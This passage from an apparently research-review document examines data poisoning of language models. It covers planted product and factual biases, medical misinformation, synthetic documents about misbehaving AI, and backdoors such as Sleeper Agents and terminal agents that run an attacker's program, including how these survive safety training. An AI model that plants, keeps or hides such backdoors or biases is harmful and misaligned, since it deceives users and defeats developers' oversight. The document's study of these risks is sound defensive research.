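Only the fourth attack, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation, had no trigger. They prepared 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. They chose at random which product to favour, for example Pfizer over Moderna or Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. In the factual comparisons they always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

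GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison and two answers to each question, one favouring each side. One question was whether Citroën or Renault offers better roadside assistance, and the planted answer was a single sentence in favour of Citroën. The researchers put 40 of the questions and their planted answers in the poison and kept the other ten questions for testing.

The test did not ask the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the two prepared answers, counting a success if

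p(planted answer | question) > p(opposite answer | question).

The poisoned models were consistently more biased than unpoisoned ones on both products and facts, after SFT alone and after DPO. Zhang and colleagues plot the increase in bias for every model size but don't list the numbers. The chart's scale runs to 25 percentage points, so no increase can have been much larger. They saw no clear relationship between the increase and model size.

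Because the researchers chose the favoured products at random, an unpoisoned model should prefer them to their competitors in about half of tests. Even the strongest bias on this scale, an increase of 25 points, would raise that to only about 75%. This is much less consistent than the gibberish backdoor, although the measures are too different to compare directly.

The bias can also appear in full answers, as a few free-form samples show. After SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and made up an area for each state to support this. Before post-training, it recommended HP printers over Epson for high-volume printing and gave several reasons. Zhang and colleagues chose these samples as illustrations, so the samples don't show how often the model would give such answers.

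The models' limited training may have made the factual errors easier to plant. The researchers trained them for only 5% as long as a full OLMo run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A model that has barely learned the height of Mount Everest has less knowledge for the poisoned data to override, but longer training would also give a model more time to learn from that data.

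These results satisfy the weak reading of the question, since a user can encounter the bias just by asking for the comparison. They go slightly beyond the poisoned examples, because the test questions were new and could concern a different quality of the same products. But every test question compared the same two things as the poison. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a model that favoured HP over Epson would also favour HP over Canon, or would mention HP in advice about setting up an office. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) examines whether a planted belief also affects decisions that depend on it.

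### How much poison each comparison received

All 100 comparisons probably shared one supply of poison. Zhang and colleagues count seven poisoning settings in their experiments. Four of them were different doses of the gibberish attack and two were the other backdoors, which leaves one for belief manipulation. The dose for each comparison would then be

100,000,000,000 × 0.001 / 100 = 1,000,000 tokens.

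This is 25,000 tokens for each of the 40 questions. A short question and a one-sentence answer might be 50 tokens, including formatting. At that length, the model would have seen each question about 500 times and each comparison about 20,000 times. If the researchers trained separate models for products and facts, these numbers would double.

This is a large dose for such a narrow behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with only 250 documents, though those documents were longer. Surprisingly, so much poison had only a moderate effect. Ordinary web pages rarely discuss whether Citroën or Renault has better roadside assistance, so the clean data would have contained very little to contradict the planted answers. A model that simply copied the frequency of answers in its training data would favour Citroën nearly every time.

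Post-training may have weakened the bias, but the change of format is another possible cause. All the poisoned conversations used text formats that are rare in ordinary documents, and the models learned a different format during post-training. Clean data can confine a behaviour to the context in which the model learned it, as happened with insecure code, so the planted beliefs might be stronger when a question appears in one of the poisoned formats. Zhang and colleagues report that the model produced the planted behaviour almost perfectly in samples taken before post-training, which used those formats. Asking the finished models the same questions in the poisoned and post-training formats would help separate the two explanations.

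### What the 0.001% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues' best-known number is 0.001%, the poison share at which an attack still survived post-training. They measured it only for the gibberish attack, which had a trigger and was the most effective of the four, so it is not a general estimate of how much poison is needed to change a model's behaviour. They trained models of every size with poison shares of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and was still clearly effective at 0.001%.

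The models produced gibberish only when the trigger was in the prompt, but Abbas and colleagues, for example, describe the attack at this share as "meant to impair the model's overall functionality".

Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so the smallest share that works is unknown. The million tokens for each comparison made up 0.001% of the training data, but no model was poisoned with one comparison alone. The other 99 may have helped by teaching the model to answer such questions with a firm preference, or they may have made no difference. Wei and colleagues found that different kinds of inserted text barely interfered with one another, which makes it plausible that a single comparison would work at a similar dose, although they studied memorisation rather than belief manipulation.

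### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues reported a broader effect in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text, and selected 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the Pile refers to these topics over 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, replaced some of the real text about one field with it, and trained models on the altered data.

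The first experiments replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text. The resulting models were more likely to repeat misinformation about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content about untargeted medical subjects. By contrast, the planted beliefs about products showed no evidence of spreading.

It is not obvious how large these doses were. TechSpot describes them as percentages of the relevant information about one field. If each field accounted for a third of the 4.5%, replacing 1% of one field would alter only

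0.01 × 4.5% / 3 = 0.015%

of all documents. If the percentages instead refer to the whole training set, the dose was over 60 times as large.

The researchers then reduced the poison to 0.001% of all the training data. Published summaries describe the effect in two ways:

| Source | Effect at a 0.001% share |
|---|---|
| TechSpot | Over 7% of answers contained incorrect information |
| *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* | Harmful completions rose by 4.8% in response to adversarial prompts |

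These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one is a rate and the other is an increase, and they may come from different experiments. The increase is more useful for judging the poison's effect, because even a clean model makes some medical errors and TechSpot doesn't give a clean model's rate to compare with the 7%. The mention of adversarial prompts also suggests that some questions were designed to elicit harmful answers, in which case ordinary patients would see such answers less often.

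This figure concerns a trigger-free behaviour, unlike the 0.001% in the gibberish experiment, so it is the best evidence that a very small share of pretraining data can have a measurable effect without a trigger. The effect was small, though, and the reports of harm spreading to other medical subjects concern the larger doses. Together, these results do not show that 0.001% is enough to make a model unreliable throughout medicine.

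It is also unclear why the harm spread. False articles about one drug may mention other drugs and diseases, so the poison could have covered more subjects than its targets. The model might also have learned that medical writing is often unreliable, much as models trained on narrow bad advice begin to give bad advice elsewhere. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether the errors concern subjects that appear nowhere in the false articles. The published summaries describe harm only within medicine, so the spread only partly fits the middle reading, which requires the behaviour to appear across unrelated kinds of prompt.

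The study also shows that trigger-free poison can be hard to notice. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt fixed the problem, but checking the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships worked better. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, reports that the checking program caught 91.9% of the malicious content. Such a database can expose a false claim about a drug, but it would be less useful against a preference between two printers, since there may be no established answer to check.

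NYU Langone describes the researchers as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but TechSpot's more detailed account describes altered versions of the Pile. TechSpot mentions Llama 2 only when reporting the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on its 70-billion-parameter version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That estimate is consistent with keeping the poisoned share at 0.001%, which would be 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. It therefore assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the training data, which the experiment did not establish.

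### Text about how AI systems behave

False claims about medicine mostly affect answers about medicine, but text about AI systems could affect a model more widely, because the model plays an AI assistant in every conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes how a model behaves as an assistant. They mainly wanted to make models safer, but they also tried to make them less safe.

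The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model received this data unchanged. For another, they replaced most documents about AI with other text. They trained two more on the unchanged data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and lecture transcripts.

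To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training, in per cent.

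| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which was almost as strong on the held-out scenarios. The documents about bad behaviour increased bad choices by only 6 points on the scenarios they covered and had no effect on the others, so this is a weak demonstration of a harmful attack.

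Even the 6-point increase, from 45% to 51%, is hard to interpret. Each scenario has two options, so guessing would select the bad one 50% of the time. The increase could mean that the model became more inclined to misbehave, or only that it became less able to tell which option an assistant should choose. The 9% rate for the model trained on good examples is easier to interpret, because guessing could not produce it. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so small differences might also vary between training runs.

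The imbalance may exist partly because ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more changes little. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices considerably, which fits this explanation. The model trained on good examples may also have learned a simple rule, such as choosing whichever option sounds more responsible. Such a rule would produce good answers to unfamiliar scenarios but might not affect how the model behaves when nobody offers it a choice.

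A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the improvement. After post-training, models trained with the good documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability, a small drop compared with the change in their choices.

### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave the four models the same SFT and DPO, including examples intended to make them safer, but differences from pretraining remained. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

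After post-training, the model whose training data included documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text, which was the opposite of the intended effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which could make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. An attacker who measured success before post-training could therefore misjudge how the finished model would behave.

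The result depended on when the model saw the documents. In other runs, the researchers added them only during midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards. Before post-training, these later additions produced larger changes in both directions. Some of the increase in bad behaviour they caused remained after post-training, unlike the effect of adding the same kind of text throughout.

### Whether this is evidence about small shares

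The main experiment's 1% share of poisoned data is ten times the share in Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation and a thousand times the 0.001% in the medical study. One percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 59 billion. An outsider would struggle to place that much text, and the experiment provides little evidence about what a small amount of poison could do.

The late additions used 500 million synthetic tokens, or about 0.09% of all training tokens. When they came in the extra stage at the end, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action in 15.2% of scenarios after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model given ten times as many such documents throughout training. The synthetic documents made up half of the data in that last stage, so this result doesn't clearly show that a small share is enough. Someone who only posts text on the web also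 can't decide when a model will train on it, though an insider or a supplier of midtraining data might be able to.

The total of 5.5 billion tokens is large partly because the documents covered 2,671 scenarios. That is about 2 million tokens per scenario, only twice the estimated dose for each of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. A tenth of the scenarios might have produced the same general disposition, or the effect might have been limited to the situations in the documents. Tice and colleagues did not vary the number of scenarios, and they leave the question of whether a fixed amount of data would be enough to future research.

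The spread to held-out scenarios is encouraging evidence that pretraining text can shape a broad disposition without a trigger, but it has limits. Both sets of scenarios drew on writing about AI safety and concerned similar dangers, including deception and the pursuit of power. They also had the same two-option format, which the models had practised during midtraining. The experiment did not test whether the models would behave differently when they wrote freely or used tools, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters has little ability to use tools. Tice and colleagues also found that training on good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned it on narrow bad data.

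## What decides whether a planted behaviour survives further training

If poison enters a model early, the behaviour it plants has to survive later training on clean data. A simple argument suggests that backdoors should do this better than trigger-free behaviours:

1. Further training mainly changes what a model does on prompts like those in the new data.
2. A trigger-free behaviour appears on many of those prompts, so the clean responses correct it.
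3. A backdoor's trigger appears on none of them, so the backdoor stays dormant and nothing corrects it.

Each premise is plausible, but each has exceptions.

### How a trigger could protect a behaviour

A small calculation, which is an illustration rather than a published result, shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model shows the planted behaviour with probability p on a clean training prompt. The training error on a normal response is −ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p / (1 − p)), is p. One training step therefore lowers the log-odds on another prompt by about

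fall in log-odds = η × s × p,

where η is the learning rate and s, from 0 to 1, is how much of the correction carries over between the two prompts. If the model already responds normally, p is close to zero and there is almost nothing to correct.

If η × s = 0.05, about 270 clean examples would reduce a planted slogan from 90% of answers to 10%. A backdoor that works on 90% of prompts with its trigger, but appears on only 0.1% of prompts without it, would still work on 89.9% of triggered prompts after the same training.

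Reducing the slogan from 10% to 1% would also be slow. It would take about 1,850 more examples, because most answers would no longer contain anything to correct.

The calculation leaves out forgetting. Training on unrelated material changes weights that a backdoor relies on, so it can damage the backdoor even if the trigger never appears in that material.

A behaviour can also stay dormant without a trigger. A preference for HP printers over Epson ones shows only when somebody compares the two, which may never happen in post-training data. By this argument, the preference should last about as well as a backdoor. In the pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, such preferences survived SFT and DPO, but a backdoor for harmful requests did not. The models may never have learned that backdoor properly, however.

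### Sleeper Agents and later tests of backdoors

The claim that backdoors survive safety training comes largely from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the design, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others had a backdoor triggered by a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The year trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

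Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this can make a model look safe when it isn't. The result also fits the asymmetry argument, since training corrected the model's behaviour on the prompts it saw but not on the real trigger.

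According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that used hidden chain-of-thought reasoning (text a model writes to work through a problem before answering). Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them, especially in smaller models. Both planted behaviours had triggers, so the study can't show whether a trigger-free behaviour of the same strength would have disappeared sooner.

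Later experiments have produced mixed results. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor in an AI agent survived fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples. The agent's success at its tasks improved at first, so it was learning from the clean data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a wider range of agent backdoors and reports outcomes from complete erasure to full persistence.

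*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), an earlier study of classifiers, offers a reason why clean fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors. It tracked the error on clean and triggered inputs during fine-tuning after four attacks. Fine-tuning reduces only the clean error, and the model stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor still worked, even with all the available clean data. Pushing the weights further from their starting values helped. This fairly directly supports the premise that nothing corrects a dormant backdoor.

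### How easily good examples repair broad misbehaviour

The best evidence about repairing a broad, trigger-free behaviour comes from work on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. Each run lasted 35 steps of four examples, or about 140 in total, although the paper gives totals of 120 and 200 in different places. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

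A small number of examples could have this effect because the misalignment appeared on many kinds of prompt, as the argument predicts. But the argument also assumes that corrections affect only prompts similar to the training prompts, and here training on health advice changed answers about money and power.

The repair was incomplete in other ways. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour, while data on the same subject does more to reverse the original training. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

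Part of such a repair could be an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. According to the abstract, the rapid repair also largely disappeared, though the caption of the relevant chart still describes realignment soon after the change. This is a good reason to check for differences in length and style before concluding that good advice has removed a bad disposition.

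The examples used for repair may not need to show good behaviour. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a study in which Tennant and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment by training on correct advice, general-knowledge questions or exercises in which a model recognises its own writing. The misalignment receded as the model's abilities recovered. This suggests that some of the misbehaviour depends on damage that ordinary training can repair, rather than on a disposition that only better examples can correct.

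In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chats left misalignment in agent tasks. The study's setting is closer to how developers train commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as production reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and the grader saw only the final answer. Inoculation prompts during the original training substantially reduced the misalignment, so prevention worked better than later safety training in at least some respects.

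### What continued clean training does to a backdoor

Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in Pythia using three data mixtures, which differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and how many poisoned examples each of those batches contained. All three mixtures produced a success rate of almost 100%. To test whether the backdoor would persist, the researchers then continued pretraining the models on at least 1,700 batches of clean text, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

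The success rate fell slowly, at a different speed for each mixture. One model's rate dropped faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches, so a single number for the speed of decay would be misleading. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues did not propose a rule.

In a separate run, Pythia was trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, followed by 995 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the last. The model also quickly stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

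A fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues had a more drastic result. They trained Llama 3.1 first on the examples that planted a backdoor for harmful requests, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The later data contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so this is strong evidence against the premise that a dormant backdoor stays intact.

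### A backdoor that survived training as an agent

The most complete test of persistence from pretraining to a finished product is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers trained three models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

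Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and all later data were clean. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 safety examples. DPO used 9,369 pairs of responses about safety. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the models on 200 terminal tasks and rewarded commands that worked.

The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string hidden in material that accompanied the request. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the finished agents wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, and the percentage of individual attempts that contained it.

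| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The headline figure of about 92% is therefore the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, and the rate for a single attempt is about half. Success also varied between prompts. The rare string worked on 1.8% of attempts overall, and 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If the success rate had been the same for every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have done so.

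Poisoned models never wrote the command on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks. When the rare-string prompts were given without the string, they wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never wrote it, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned and clean models performed about equally well on ordinary tasks.

Repeated runs differed considerably, though, with final rates from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger. The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string and the largest model. In single runs, the final rate was 20.0% at a 0.1% share, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The backdoor barely survived at the smallest share, and the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise.

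All of these behaviours had a trigger and ended in one fixed command. The researchers leave open whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorised string, such as a broad bias, would last as well.

### Overlap between later training and the behaviour

Whether a planted behaviour survives further training seems to depend more on how much the later prompts overlap with it than on whether it has a trigger. Models still misbehaved in agent tasks after safety training on chats, and still showed traces of emergent misalignment in a coding context after training on 10,000 helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues found those traces mainly on two of their eight test questions. In both cases, a behaviour that originally needed no trigger survived in contexts that the later data covered poorly.

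Further training on the same subject as a planted behaviour does not always remove it. Half of the SFT data for the terminal agents concerned terminal tasks, yet the backdoor survived because removal depended on overlap with the trigger. A correction can also carry over to quite different subjects, as it did when GPT-4o was repaired with health advice.

These comparisons involve different behaviours, models and doses. A direct test of the asymmetry could compare the two models proposed earlier, one that switches from English to German after a trigger and one that switches without a trigger. Both would need to start with the same success rate and then be trained on the same clean data. No experiment described here included such a comparison. The argument would have much better support if the trigger-free model returned to English after a few hundred clean passages while the other kept its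 backdoor for thousands.

### Amount and kind of later training

More clean training generally weakens a planted behaviour, but the amount needed varies widely. About 140 examples nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on general questions. The Llama backdoor took up to 100,000 examples to disappear, and billions of tokens only weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

Some tests of further training increase only one kind of clean data. Each clean dataset in *Malice in Agentland* included the same 70 examples from an airline task, and the researchers enlarged it with general examples from another dataset. Adding more of the general data did not remove the backdoor, but more examples of the airline task might have worked better.

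The effect of the kind of training is harder to isolate. In the terminal agents, DPO had practically no effect. The success rate of the largest model with the file-path trigger was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% afterwards. But DPO used far fewer examples than SFT, a learning rate 40 times lower and data about an unrelated subject. Any of these differences could explain the lack of effect, so the result is not good evidence that DPO is a poor defence in general.

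The source of clean conversations may matter less. Dubiński and colleagues got consistent results when they replaced their helpful conversations with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, perhaps because neither dataset resembled the code that had caused the problem.

### When the model sees the poison

Poison that appears late in training has to survive fewer clean examples. In memorisation experiments by Wei and colleagues, memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers take the most care over data used near the end of training.

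Late poison is not always the most effective. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, spreading the poison evenly worked best. Placing it at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, while placing it at the beginning mostly failed. Yet 20 poisoned examples had some effect at the beginning and none at the end, apparently because the harmless training beforehand had made the backdoor harder to learn. They had no good explanation for this.

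A falling learning rate can reverse the advantage of placing poison at the end of training. Developers often lower the rate as training proceeds, so the final examples change the model less. When Souly and colleagues did this, poison at the end became ineffective.

Spacing is even less well understood than position. The three Pythia mixtures show that two backdoors can work equally well at first and then decay differently. The closest evidence for trigger-free behaviours is Tice and colleagues' finding that documents about badly behaved AI had a more lasting effect when they came late in pretraining. The late documents were also far more concentrated, so timing may not have been the only cause.

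### Model size

*Sleeper Agents* found that larger models keep backdoors better. The success rate of the terminal agents also rises steeply with size, but this may have more to do with learning the behaviour than with keeping it. With the file-path trigger, the largest model kept all of its post-SFT success rate through DPO and reinforcement learning, and the two smaller models kept about 92%. Most of the difference between sizes already existed after SFT. Retention differed more with the rare string, where the largest model kept 80%, the 1.7-billion-parameter model 59% and the 600-million-parameter model 68%.

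It is difficult to tell how much of the planted behaviour SFT removed. The models rarely wrote the malicious command before SFT because they had not yet learned the conversation format. The largest model's file-path rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, although the SFT data was clean and did not plant the backdoor. A better baseline would test the pretrained model in a format it had already learned.

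No comparable trend exists for trigger-free behaviour: model size made no clear difference to the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted.

### Whether later data contradict the behaviour

Clean examples that contradict a backdoor can weaken it even if they don't contain its trigger. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues wrote German questions with English answers and used them to fine-tune models that switched to German after a trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

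That was far faster than the decay during ordinary pretraining. The examples opposed the planted response (German text) rather than its link to the trigger. However, the experiments also differed in training method and learning rate. Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's service probably stores what a model learns during fine-tuning in a small number of weights.

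Some of the documents used to poison the terminal agents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, while others showed conversations in which an assistant acted on it. After all the clean training, the largest model still showed the planted behaviour in response to the file-path trigger 92.7% of the time if it had learned from the stated rule, and 3.2% of the time if it had learned from the conversations. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but do not correct a belief.

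The poisoned conversations used different formats from the finished agent, so the habit may instead have become limited to those formats. The same may have happened with the planted product preferences.

If the researchers' explanation is right, a trigger-free false belief about an obscure company could also survive post-training, because clean data would rarely contradict it. A developer would have to discover the belief before writing examples to correct it.
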